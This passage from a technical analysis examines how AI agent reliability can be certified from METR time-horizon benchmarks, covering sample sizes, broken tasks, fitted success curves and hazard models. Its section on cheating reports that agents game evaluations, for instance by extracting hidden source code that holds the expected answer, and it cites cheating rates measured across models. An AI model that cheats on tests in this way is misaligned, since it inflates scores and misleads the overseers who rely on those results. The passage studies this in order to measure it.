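The same formula applies to task families, with m as the number of tasks in a family and r as the correlation between their results. Suppose 30 long tasks come from ten families of three, with a correlation of 0.3. The effective sample size is 30 / (1 + 2 × 0.3), or about 19, and a perfect score gives a lower bound of about 85 percent.

METR allows for similarity between tasks in the same family when it fits its success curves. It divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 20 counts about 4.5 times as much as a family of one. To calculate confidence intervals, it resamples whole families first, then tasks within families, then attempts. A simple count of passes and failures doesn't adjust for this similarity.

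Results on similar tasks can rise together, as they did for Claude Opus 4.6. METR has made 34 of its tasks public, including all five from RE-Bench. When METR left out the public tasks, the model's 50 percent horizon fell by 40 percent, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. The RE-Bench tasks accounted for almost all of that drop. On four of the five, Opus 4.5 had passed 0 to 50 percent of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 passed 86 to 100 percent. The RE-Bench tasks focus on optimisation, and Opus 4.6 seems to be particularly good at it. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks.

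An evaluator short of money may run only part of a benchmark, which makes the choice of tasks more important. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, studied when a partial run ranks two agents the same way as the full benchmark. Huang replayed published results from four benchmarks in many task orders.

A partial run counted as sufficient if wrong verdicts in either direction stayed within 5 percent, no more than 5 percent of cases reached a verdict before covering the required groups of tasks, and no more than 25 percent of comparisons remained undecided.

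| Benchmark | Kind of task | Tasks compared | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | operating apps through code | 585 | 15 percent |
| tau-bench | dealing with customers | 278 | 25 percent |
| SWE-bench Verified | repairing software | about 496 | 90 percent |
| SWE-bench Lite | repairing software | about 300 | more than 95 percent |

The main obstacle on the two software benchmarks was comparisons that ended without a verdict. With a quarter of SWE-bench Verified, wrong verdicts were within the limit, but 94 percent of comparisons remained undecided.

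Huang also tested starting with the cheapest tasks. On tau-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks made up 11.5 percent of the cost but never covered the required groups. Using them also led to the wrong verdict in four of the five cases where one agent led by more than 5 percentage points. Starting with the cheapest long tasks carries the same risk.

These percentages don't justify shortening a certification test, because a certificate has to cover tasks that the agent has never attempted. Huang's results concern comparisons within completed benchmarks, and Huang makes no claim about future tasks.

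### Broken tasks

A task is broken if correct work gets a failing grade, for example because the instructions are confusing or the scoring program has an error. If 2 percent of tasks are broken and an agent passes all the others, its chance of passing 299 in a row is 0.98^299, or about 0.2 percent.

The table shows how often a flawless agent would pass each test that permits no failures.

| Share of tasks that are broken | 14 trials (80 percent reliability) | 59 trials (95 percent) | 299 trials (99 percent) |
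|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 99 percent | 94 percent | 74 percent |
| 0.5 percent | 93 percent | 74 percent | 22 percent |
| 1 percent | 87 percent | 55 percent | 5 percent |
| 2 percent | 75 percent | 30 percent | 0.2 percent |

Running more trials does not correct for broken tasks. If 2 percent of tasks are broken, the flawless agent's measured success rate settles at 98 percent. After 20 failures in 1,000 trials, an evaluator would conclude with 95 percent confidence that the agent's reliability is below 99 percent. Such errors are a form of *label noise*, or incorrect recorded results, which limits how high a reliability the suite can certify.

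METR's revision of its suite shows that faults of this kind are common enough to matter. METR removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 more, about a third in all. It says it generally did so because of confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or tasks that an agent could easily pass by cheating. Not every fault would have made a good solution fail, and the revision should have reduced the error rate. Even so, certifying 99 percent reliability requires a far cleaner suite than the original.

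An evaluator who inspects each failure and excludes broken tasks should also check a random sample of passes. Checking only the failures leaves every undeserved pass in place, which raises the measured reliability. The evaluator should decide before the test what counts as a broken task.

### Cheating

An agent cheats when it gets a passing score by exploiting a fault in the test or by breaking the rules. Suppose an agent does 90 percent of tasks properly and passes nine in ten of the rest by cheating. If the grader misses the cheating, the agent's measured success rate is 99 percent, so it has a 55 percent chance of passing the 59-trial test for 95 percent reliability. Without the cheating, its chance would be 0.2 percent.

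In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The 50 percent horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these runs:

- about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours
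- more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success
- about 71 hours if METR discarded the runs, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

Cheating rates vary widely between models. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of the tracker's benchmarks measures the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged across 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports rates from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs.

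These rates may not carry over to long research tasks, and 25 scenarios is a small sample of the ways an agent might cheat. But the rates differ between models, so an evaluator cannot apply one correction to every model. Even a rate of 0.8 percent would matter for a 99 percent certificate, which permits a failure rate of only 1 percent.

Cheating can also go undetected. The UK's AI Security Institute used a language model to review each agent's reasoning and actions for cheating, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model may have missed some cases.

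When the evaluator does detect cheating, the run doesn't show whether the agent could have done the task honestly. To be cautious, the evaluator should count the run as a failure when certifying a level of reliability, but as a success when trying to show that the agent falls short of that level. Suppose an agent cheats in 6 of 300 runs and passes the rest honestly. A certificate should use the lower bound of 96.1 percent, which counts the six runs as failures, because the 99.0 percent bound assumes they were successes.

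### Three hundred tasks in each length band

Kwa estimated that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each length band. In METR's January 2026 note on the limits of its method, he added that label noise would have to be far below 1 percent. His figure is almost the same as the 299 straight passes needed to certify 99 percent reliability, and nearly ten times the number of tasks of eight hours or more in METR's suite.

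Kwa asks for diverse tasks because a narrow suite could miss the kind of task that the agent fails in real use. Suppose one task in 100 is of a kind that the agent always fails. A sample of 299 independently drawn tasks has a 5 percent chance of containing none of them. If the evaluator instead draws 30 kinds of task and writes about ten tasks of each kind, the suite is about the same size, but the chance of missing the weakness rises to 0.99^30, or 74 percent, so the agent would usually get a perfect score.

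The noise requirement is just as demanding. Kwa warns that if faulty tasks capped every model's success rate at 98 percent, METR would estimate every 99 percent horizon as zero. Even if only 0.1 percent of tasks were broken, a set of 300 would have about a one in four chance of containing at least one.

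## Success curves fitted across task lengths

METR's suite has far fewer than 300 tasks in each length band, so METR fits one curve to an agent's results at all lengths, assuming that the success rate falls smoothly as tasks get longer. Results on hundreds of short and medium tasks then contribute to the estimate for long tasks, where results are scarce. The curve also gives an estimate of the task length at which the agent would reach any given success rate, including 99 percent, even if the suite has too few tasks to check that estimate.

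### METR's logistic curve

Kwa and colleagues model an agent's success rate on tasks that take a person time t as:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

On a chart with task length on a logarithmic scale, this is an S-shaped *logistic* curve. METR estimates two parameters separately for each agent:

- h is the 50 percent horizon. When t equals h, the ratio is 1 and the success rate is one half.
- b is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by 2^b. A slope of 1 halves the odds, and a slope of 0.6 cuts them by about a third.

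To find the horizon at any success rate p, set the formula equal to p and solve for t:

(t / h)^b = 1/p − 1

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

The term in brackets is 1/4 at 80 percent, 1/19 at 95 percent and 1/99 at 99 percent.

The fitting procedure finds the h and b that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Every horizon is calculated from these two numbers, so the horizons are not independent measurements. Kwa wrote for METR in January 2026 that an agent can shorten its 80 percent horizon by getting better at very hard tasks. The extra successes flatten the curve, which lowers the predicted success rate on easier tasks.

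### Claude Opus 4.6 as an example

In March 2026, Alexander Barry of METR tested how much the horizons depend on modelling choices. He concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest 50 percent horizon, at 11 hours 59 minutes (719 minutes). His results imply an 80 percent horizon of about 70 minutes. Those two figures determine the slope:

b = ln 4 / ln (719 / 70) = 1.386 / 2.329 = 0.595

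The 99 percent horizon follows:

719 minutes × (1/99)^(1/0.595) = 0.32 minutes, or about 19 seconds

Barry also fitted a version in which all agents share one slope. His figures imply a slope of 0.84 and, for Opus 4.6, a 50 percent horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 96 minutes. The 99 percent horizon is then about 2 minutes, more than six times as long as in the first fit.

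The estimates spread out at high success rates because the formula raises a very small number to the power 1/b, where b is the slope. If the slope rises from 0.60 to 0.66, the 80 percent horizon lengthens by 23 percent, but the 99 percent horizon doubles.

The curve predicts 99 percent success on tasks that take a person 19 seconds. The suite has 66 tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, and a perfect score on them would give a lower bound of 95.6 percent on the success rate. The results therefore could not show that the agent is 99 percent reliable even on tasks this short.

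The choice of slope matters even more for a pause trigger set at 40-hour tasks. The next table shows the 50 percent horizon an agent would need for each curve to predict the required success rate at 40 hours.

| Required success rate at 40 hours | 50 percent horizon needed, slope 0.595 | 50 percent horizon needed, slope 0.84 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | about 410 hours | about 210 hours |
| 95 percent | about 5,600 hours | about 1,300 hours |
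| 99 percent | about 90,000 hours | about 9,600 hours |

At 2,000 working hours a year, the task lengths in the last row come to 45 years of work on one curve and nearly five years on the other. No evaluator could time people on tasks of either length.

### How METR calculates its intervals

METR's confidence intervals come from a *hierarchical bootstrap*, which estimates how much the horizon would vary if the suite contained a different selection of tasks. METR resamples task families, then tasks, then attempts, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others are left out. It then refits the curve to the new dataset and records the horizon.

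Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times. For a 95 percent interval, METR discards the lowest and highest 2.5 percent of the recorded horizons.

This method accounts well for luck in the choice of tasks. Barry considers this luck the main source of uncertainty and often puts it at a factor of two in either direction. The January 2026 revision of the task suite provided a partial check. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on the new tasks, the results generally fell within the earlier intervals.

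The bootstrap does not test the shape of the curve, because all 10,000 fits are logistic. They also all use the same recorded human times. If the agent's true success rate levels off at 98 percent as tasks get shorter, every fit will still give a task length at which the agent succeeds 99 percent of the time. An interval for the 99 percent horizon could therefore be narrow and still be wrong.

The intervals are already wide at 50 percent. The upper end for Opus 4.6 is 66 hours, more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite. Cotra explains that the suite was nearly saturated, meaning the best agents passed most of it. Some resampled datasets therefore contain too few failures on long tasks to estimate precisely where the curve crosses 50 percent.

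METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current task suite. A 40-hour trigger is two and a half times that limit.

### Modelling choices that change the result

Until March 3, 2026, METR's code also mistakenly included a *regularization* term, a penalty that grew with the square of the slope, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. Correcting this lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent. The mistake had generally made 80 percent horizons too short.

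Easy tasks cause a more persistent problem. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail them. The fitting procedure penalises each failure by the logarithm of the probability that the curve gave it, so a failure rated at one in 1,000 is penalised ten times as heavily as one rated at one in two. Minimising these penalties flattens the whole curve, which lengthens a strong agent's 50 percent horizon and shortens its 80 percent horizon.

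Barry demonstrated this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. Although the altered record was better than the real one, the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80 percent horizon rose from about 70 minutes to more than 2 hours. By the same formula, the 99 percent horizon would rise from 19 seconds to about 4 or 5 minutes. A few failures on easy tasks, some of which may be grading errors, can change the 99 percent horizon more than tenfold.

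Barry then compared the logistic curve with other curves. The table shows four of the fits for Opus 4.6. The 50 and 80 percent horizons come from undoing the percentage adjustments in his results, and the other two rows come from each curve's formula.

| Success rate | Logistic, own slope | Logistic with a 99.5 percent ceiling | Weibull | Logistic, shared slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 12.0 hours | 11.2 hours | 11.2 hours | 8.4 hours |
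| 80 percent | 70 minutes | 77 minutes | 68 minutes | 96 minutes |
| 95 percent | 5 minutes | 6 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 99 percent | 19 seconds | 11 seconds | 8 seconds | 2 minutes |

The ceiling version assumes that an agent fails at least 1 in 200 tasks, however easy they are. Barry took the idea from research on human reliability, which suggests failure rates of 1 in 200 to 1 in 100 on trivial tasks, and says he did not consider the exact value carefully. With a failure rate of 1 in 100, the ceiling would be 99 percent, and the agent could not exceed it even on the shortest tasks. The Weibull curve comes from survival analysis, with failure at a task treated like a death.

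Barry used *cross-validation* to see which curves predict best. For each agent, he removed one task family at a time, fitted the curve to the remaining results and compared its predictions with the removed results. The shared-slope curve did best on both of his error measures, and he concluded that the noise added by estimating a separate slope for each agent outweighs the benefit. The Weibull and most of the other logistic fits were similarly accurate.

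A curve's cross-validation score depends mostly on its accuracy at task lengths where agents often succeed and often fail. Predicting 98 rather than 99 percent success on short tasks barely changes the score. Curves with 99 percent horizons of 8 seconds and 2 minutes therefore predict the available results about equally well.

Thicker-tailed curves can give far more extreme answers. Barry also tried a Cauchy curve, which allows many more failures on easy tasks. If a Cauchy curve is fitted to the same two points as the first column (12 hours at 50 percent and 70 minutes at 80 percent), its 95 percent horizon is one second and its 99 percent horizon is far below a billionth of a second. These horizons aren't credible as measurements, but the 19-second figure comes from the same two points and also depends on the choice of curve.

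### Errors in the human times

The curve treats each task's human time as exact, but Barry estimated that only 80 percent of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of the true task length. Researchers' estimates of task length are noisier than timed attempts.

He estimated the effect with SIMEX, a method that adds extra noise to the task lengths, measures how the horizon changes, and extends that trend back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, this correction cut the 50 percent horizon by 36 percent, to 7 hours 38 minutes, and lengthened the 80 percent horizon by 9 percent, to 76 minutes. With METR's public tasks also removed, the 50 percent horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the headline figure.

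The adjustment brings the four fits in the table closer together. Their 99 percent horizons now range from about 40 seconds to 2 minutes, so noise in the human times explains part of their disagreement. Barry advises against relying on the exact numbers. When he added about as much noise as he believes the data already contain, the 50 percent horizon sometimes did not change and sometimes more than doubled.

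In a simpler check, Barry capped all task lengths at eight hours, reasoning that several longer ones were probably overestimates. This lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by 10 to 15 percent, a smaller change than in the previous check.

The effect of errors in recorded task times also depends on the type of error. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's results for individual runs, finds that the fitted curve is too shallow if recorded times scatter around the true times, but that the slope is unaffected if true times scatter around the recorded ones. In the first case, 1/b comes out 5.8 percent too high at Barry's noise level for a single timed attempt and 10.9 percent too high at Barry's level for a researcher's estimate. Correcting the larger error for Opus 4.6, with its 50 percent horizon held fixed, would lengthen the 80 percent horizon by about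 a quarter and more than double the 99 percent horizon, to about 41 seconds.

Another source of error is that METR calculates human times from successful attempts only. When a skilled person works on a task for six hours and gives up, that suggests the task takes longer than six hours, but METR excludes the attempt. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler found that taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. Barry's noise adjustment for Opus 4.6 lowered its 50 percent horizon by about a third, so the published horizons may be either too long or too short.

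ErnestScribbler also found that including uncertainty about human times widened the confidence intervals by a modest 14 percent. The wider intervals still do not cover systematic errors, which would move the horizons at every success rate together. For example, METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are, but this has not been tested.

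### Typical tasks and average success

Jonas Moss made a more serious criticism in a February 2026 LessWrong post, writing in its title that METR's 80 percent horizons "are an order of magnitude off". Nguyen and Fithian list the post among earlier statistical critiques.

Confusing two curves can cause an error of that size. The *typical* curve gives the chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length. The *marginal* curve averages the chance of success over all tasks of a given length, easy and hard. The two curves can cross 50 percent at the same task length but cross 80 percent at very different lengths.

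Suppose that an agent's typical curve has a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 2. Half of the tasks at each length are easy for the agent, as though they were eight times shorter, and the other half are hard, as though they were eight times longer. The horizons are then:

| Success rate | Typical curve | Marginal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80 percent | 6 hours | 73 minutes |
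| 99 percent | 72 minutes | 13 minutes |

The marginal 80 percent horizon is about one-fifth as long as the typical one. If the easy and hard tasks differed from the typical task by a factor of 16 instead of eight, it would be about one-tenth as long.

An evaluator has to certify reliability from the marginal curve, because reliability is the chance of success on a task drawn from the whole population. An evaluator who used the typical curve would certify 80 percent success on six-hour tasks, but this agent succeeds on about 53 percent of them.

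METR's fit avoids this confusion by modelling the average success rate directly, but it still assumes that the average follows a logistic curve. The average in the example doesn't follow one, because it stays near 50 percent across a wide range of lengths where the agent passes the easy tasks and fails the hard ones. A logistic curve fitted to the 50 percent horizon of 12 hours and the 80 percent horizon of 73 minutes would put the 99 percent horizon at about 22 seconds, when the true figure is 13 minutes. An evaluator who knew the 50 and 80 percent horizons exactly could still underestimate the 99 percent horizon by a factor of 35.

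### More flexible curves

Nguyen and Fithian relaxed the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. They used a *spline*, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and constrained it so that longer tasks could not be easier on average. All 26 AI models share the same spline. Barry had tried fitting a separate spline to each model, but these did no better than the simpler curves.

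One of their two statistical models also gives each task its own difficulty and each task family a shared effect, then averages over both to produce a marginal curve. The model is a version of *item response theory*, which exam designers use to estimate student ability and question difficulty together.

The spline is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally difficult for AI models. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

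This makes high reliability hard to measure. The four fits in the earlier table put Opus 4.6's 95 percent horizon at 3.5 to 15 minutes, where the curve is flat, so a small error in the success rate changes the horizon a lot. For example, if the success rate were 95 percent at 3 minutes and 94 percent at 30, an error of one percentage point could change the horizon by a factor of ten.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves by dividing the task families into five groups and predicting each group's results from the other four. The shared-slope logistic curve was more accurate than METR's original on 11 of 12 measures, which supports Barry's finding, and both spline models were more accurate than the shared-slope curve on all 12.

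Most of the gain came from older AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the three curves nearly coincided, so the splines give little reason to revise those models' 50 percent horizons. Six of the 12 measures are specific to horizons near 50 or 80 percent, and none is specific to those at 95 or 99 percent.

Nguyen and Fithian also warn about extending the curve to longer tasks. Difficulty could rise more steeply or flatten again beyond 30 hours, and checks on a logistic curve within the current range would not reveal either.

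### Longer tasks in the November 2026 update

METR's November 2026 update partly filled that gap. Newsroom America reports that it added tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. An estimate at 40 hours therefore no longer has to rely entirely on extrapolating past the longest task. Faisal reports that the exponential trend continued with those tasks included, with models reaching tasks of about a work week.

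Longer tasks should also improve the estimate of the slope. Barry identified their absence as one reason a few failures on easy tasks could distort the whole curve. When an agent passes most of the long tasks in a suite, there are too few failures at that end to keep the curve from becoming too shallow. Failures on 40-hour or 100-hour tasks would prevent this.

The improvement depends on how accurately METR knows the lengths of the new tasks. Most human times in the updated suite are estimates, which Barry found to be noisier than timed attempts. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in their title the wider problem that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

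The update also helps less with measuring 99 percent reliability. If the work-week figure is a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours, the 99 percent horizon would be about one minute with a slope of 0.595 and about ten minutes with a slope of 0.84. METR notes that measuring a 99 percent horizon would require extra tasks that are very short, so adding long ones cannot meet that need.

### Whether parallel trends support a 99 percent claim

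In response to criticism that it concentrates on 50 percent horizons, METR says it expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. It bases this on its original study, which found that 50 percent horizons doubled every 207 days and 80 percent horizons every 204 days.

This is a reasonable forecast about the rate of growth. If an agent's slope stays the same while its 50 percent horizon doubles, every other horizon doubles too. But the evidence is weaker than it looks because METR calculates both horizons from the same two-parameter curve, and the shared-slope version makes the trends parallel regardless of the data.

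Parallel growth also does not determine how long the 99 percent horizon is. Under a logistic curve, if the 80 percent horizon is R times shorter than the 50 percent horizon, the 99 percent horizon is R^3.3 times shorter than the 50 percent horizon, because ln 99 is about 3.3 times ln 4.

| Gap between 50 and 80 percent horizons | Slope | Gap between 50 and 99 percent horizons |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.00 | 99 times |
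| 5 times | 0.86 | about 210 times |
| 6 times | 0.77 | about 380 times |
| 10.3 times (Opus 4.6) | 0.595 | about 2,300 times |

The first three rows cover the range that Kwa and colleagues found in 2025. Over that range, the 80 percent gap varies by a factor of 1.5, and the 99 percent gap varies by a factor of almost 4.

Opus 4.6 falls well outside that range. Its 80 percent gap is about twice the typical 2025 value, which makes its 80 percent horizon one doubling shorter than the typical gap would. The same change shortens the 99 percent horizon by more than three doublings. The wider gap could reflect a real change in how agents fail, or it could come from noisy task lengths and failures on easy tasks, since the shared-slope fit gives a gap of 5.2. We can't tell which from a chart of 50 and 80 percent horizons.

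The 99-fold gap between the 50 and 99 percent horizons depends on the logistic shape of the curve. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a constant chance of failure throughout a task. The 99 percent horizon would then be only 69 times shorter than the 50 percent horizon, or about 10 minutes for Opus 4.6.

### Using a curve to rule out reliability

Fitted curves are more dependable for showing that an agent falls short of a threshold than that it meets one. At 40 hours, the two logistic fits for Opus 4.6 predict success rates of 33 and 21 percent, both far below 95 percent. Even if the model's 50 percent horizon were 66 hours, the top of its interval, a slope of 0.595 would give a success rate of only 57 percent at 40 hours.

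An evaluator can often rule out a threshold without choosing a curve, by assuming only that agents do no better on average on longer tasks than on shorter ones. Nguyen and Fithian assume slightly more, that success strictly falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose an agent attempts each of METR's 31 tasks of eight hours or more once and fails five. If its reliability on such tasks were 95 percent and the outcomes were independent, it would fail five or more only 1.8 percent of the time. The evaluator can therefore rule out 95 percent reliability at those lengths, and also at 40 hours for the same kind of work if success does not improve with length.

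The assumption doesn't help with certification, because a high success rate on shorter tasks doesn't guarantee any minimum success rate on longer ones. An agent that passed all 31 shorter tasks could still fail most tasks that take a week.

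## Models of how failure builds up during a task

To predict an agent's reliability on long tasks from its results on short ones, an evaluator has to assume something about how failure accumulates as the agent works. Models of this accumulation describe the *hazard*, the chance that the agent fails in the next stretch of a task, given that it hasn't failed so far. If the hazard is the same in the thirtieth hour as in the first, an evaluator can estimate it from one-hour tasks. If it is higher in the thirtieth hour, short tasks make the agent look more reliable on long work than it is.

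### A constant hazard

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford explored the simplest possibility in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counting minutes by how long a person would take. The success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying isotope:

success rate = 0.5^(t / h)

Here t is the task length and h is the 50 percent horizon, which acts as a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes 90 percent of one-day tasks completes 81 percent of two-day tasks. This would happen if a long task were a chain of subtasks and failing any one subtask meant failing the whole task.

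The half-life determines every other horizon. The horizon at success rate p is h × ln p / ln 0.5, which gives these values:

| Success rate | Share of the 50 percent horizon | 50 percent horizon needed for 40-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | about 1/3 | 124 hours |
| 95 percent | about 1/14 | 541 hours |
| 99 percent | about 1/69 | 2,759 hours |

METR's logistic curve puts the last figure at about 9,600 or 90,000 hours, depending on the slope.

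Ord drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents. They fitted about as well as the logistic curves, with one adjustable number instead of two, though he did not run a formal comparison. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes, the exponential curve predicts an 80 percent horizon of 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15 minutes.

Human success rates fell more slowly than a constant hazard predicts. People succeeded in about half of their attempts at tasks of an hour and a half. Twelve hours is eight of these half-lives, so the predicted success rate is 0.4 percent (Ord's essay gives 6.25 percent, the figure for four half-lives). The actual rate was above 20 percent. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the graph may combine people of different ability.

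### How much failure-free work a certificate takes

Under a constant hazard, the strength of a perfect record depends only on its *exposure*, meaning the combined length of all the tasks attempted, again in human time. Let R be the agent's reliability on tasks of length T. Its chance of getting through an exposure E without failing is R^(E / T). The exposure needed to certify R is therefore the earlier formula for straight passes, multiplied by the task length:

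E = T × ln 0.05 / ln R

Certifying 99 percent reliability takes about 298 T of exposure, compared with 58 T for 95 percent and 13 T for 80 percent. For 40-hour tasks, these come to about 11,900, 2,340 and 540 hours.

The next table shows four ways to certify 99 percent reliability on 40-hour tasks.

| Length of each test task | Reliability to certify at that length | Straight passes | Total exposure |
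|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 99.975 percent | 11,923 | 11,923 hours |
| 2 hours | 99.95 percent | 5,962 | 11,924 hours |
| 8 hours | 99.8 percent | 1,491 | 11,928 hours |
| 40 hours | 99 percent | 299 | 11,960 hours |

The two-hour row divides the 40-hour task into 20 steps. For all 20 to succeed 99 percent of the time, each must succeed with probability 0.99^(1/20), or about 99.95 percent. Certifying that takes 5,962 straight passes of a two-hour step, or 11,924 hours of testing. This equals about 298 runs of the full task, so splitting the task saves no testing time, apart from rounding. The total is nearly five times the 2,529 hours that people spent on timed attempts for METR's original suite.

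The steps do not have to be equally hard. If they have success rates p1 to p20 and the evaluator tests each step n times, the chance of a perfect record is (p1 × p2 × … × p20)^n. The product in brackets is the reliability on the whole task, so each step needs 299 trials, or 5,980 in all.

Short tasks are easier to write, and a laboratory can run thousands of them at once, but they make grading errors more damaging. If one task in 1,000 is broken, a flawless agent's chance of a perfect record drops from 74 percent on 299 long tasks to 0.3 percent on 5,962 short ones.

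### If the hazard rises or falls

The simplest way to let the hazard change is a Weibull curve:

success rate = exp(−(t / s)^k)

The number s sets the time scale, and k determines how the hazard changes during the task. The hazard falls if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1.

Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data in January 2026. The shape parameter k was significantly below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published that February, Ord concluded from these results that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life". The models' k values persuaded him more than the better fit did, since an extra parameter always improves the fit.

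With k at 0.6, the 99 percent horizon is about 1,160 times shorter than the 50 percent horizon, compared with 69 times under the half-life formula. Agents would do worse than that formula predicts on tasks shorter than their 50 percent horizon, and better on longer ones. Ord reported that the Weibull curve gives a 99 percent horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic curve, although the two fit the data about equally well. He slightly preferred the Weibull because he found it more plausible before considering the data, but he called 99 percent horizons "deeply uncertain".

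A falling hazard would help an evaluator who wants to rely on short tasks, because the agent would be less likely to fail in the later hours of a long task than in the early ones. Suppose an agent succeeds on 99.95 percent of two-hour tasks and the evaluator, assuming a constant hazard, infers 99 percent reliability at 40 hours. The table shows the true reliability at 40 hours for other values of k, and how many two-hour tasks the agent would have to pass for a valid certificate if the evaluator knew k.

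| k | Hazard during the task | True reliability at 40 hours | Two-hour passes needed to certify 99 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | falls | 99.7 percent | 1,799 |
| 1 | constant | 99 percent | 5,962 |
| 1.5 | rises | 95.6 percent | about 26,700 |
| 2 | rises faster | 82 percent | about 119,000 |

A perfect record on thousands of short tasks could therefore support a badly wrong certificate if the hazard rises.

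### Why a success curve cannot show the hazard

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern as Hamilton's fits even if the hazard is constant within each task, so the fits don't settle whether the hazard falls as a task goes on. Suppose half of the tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of 100 hours. The overall success rate would be 47 percent at 10 hours and 44 percent at 20. The hazard appears to fall sharply after the first 10 hours because the agent has already failed almost all of the hard tasks, leaving mostly easy ones.

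Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Ruiqi Zhao proved its extent in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* in November 2026. Zhao gives each task a difficulty multiplier Z, so that the chance of success at length t is exp(−Z × (t / s)^k). The shape k now describes how the risk of failure changes during a task, and Z describes how tasks differ in difficulty.

If Z follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, the average of exp(−Z × u) is 1 / (1 + u). Setting u to (t / h)^k gives METR's logistic curve, with slope k. A curve with a slope of 1 could therefore come from tasks that each have a constant hazard.

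Zhao shows that any k at or above the curve's slope can produce the same curve, given a suitable distribution of Z. For Claude Opus 4.6, whose fitted slope was about 0.6, the hazard inside tasks could therefore be falling, constant or rising steeply. More data of the same kind would not distinguish these cases, because their curves are identical. A Weibull fit has the same limitation, so a fitted shape of 0.6 shows only that k is at least 0.6. When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard and varied difficulty, the fitted Weibull shape was 0.53, slightly below the value that had changed Ord's mind.

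A steep curve is more informative about k. If the 80 percent horizon is more than a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, the slope is above 1, so k must also be above 1.

### What repeated runs add

Running each task twice provides some of the missing information. If the hazard is constant, the chance that both runs succeed equals the chance of success on one task twice as long and just as hard per minute, because the total risk is the same. The doubled task is harder than two separate runs if the hazard rises, since its second half is riskier than its first, and easier if the hazard falls.

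Zhao shows how to measure this. The rate at which both runs succeed at length t equals the single-run success rate at length 2^(1/k) × t, so the evaluator plots both rates against length and measures the ratio of the lengths at which they reach the same value. A factor of 2 indicates a constant hazard, a smaller factor a rising one, and a larger factor a falling one. If the agent always solves some tasks and never solves the others, the two curves coincide.

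Zhao applied the method to METR's two public sets of individual runs, one from the original task suite and one from the revised suite, which has most of the same tasks. No model's 95 percent interval was entirely within the range that indicates a falling hazard, but this does not rule out a decline. The next table covers models with a 50 percent horizon of at least 100 minutes and counts the intervals that were entirely within the range that indicates a rising hazard.

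| Runs and tasks used | First release | Second release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 models | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks that METR timed people on | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

In the second row, runs launched together may share a fault in the test equipment, which would make them agree more often than independent runs and look like a rising hazard. The third row is the main reason for caution. The finding disappears from the newer data when Zhao drops the tasks with estimated human times, and it also disappears in the six models for which Zhao could use estimated times alone. For Opus 4.6, the estimate of k from all pairs is 1.9, with an interval from 1.1 to 3.4. The interval from separate batches extends just below 1.

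The method also needs assumptions that METR's data cannot check:

- Runs of one task are independent, or at least runs in different batches are.
- The spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks.
- The overall success curve is logistic.
- METR's decisions about which tasks to rerun had nothing to do with how hard they were for their length.

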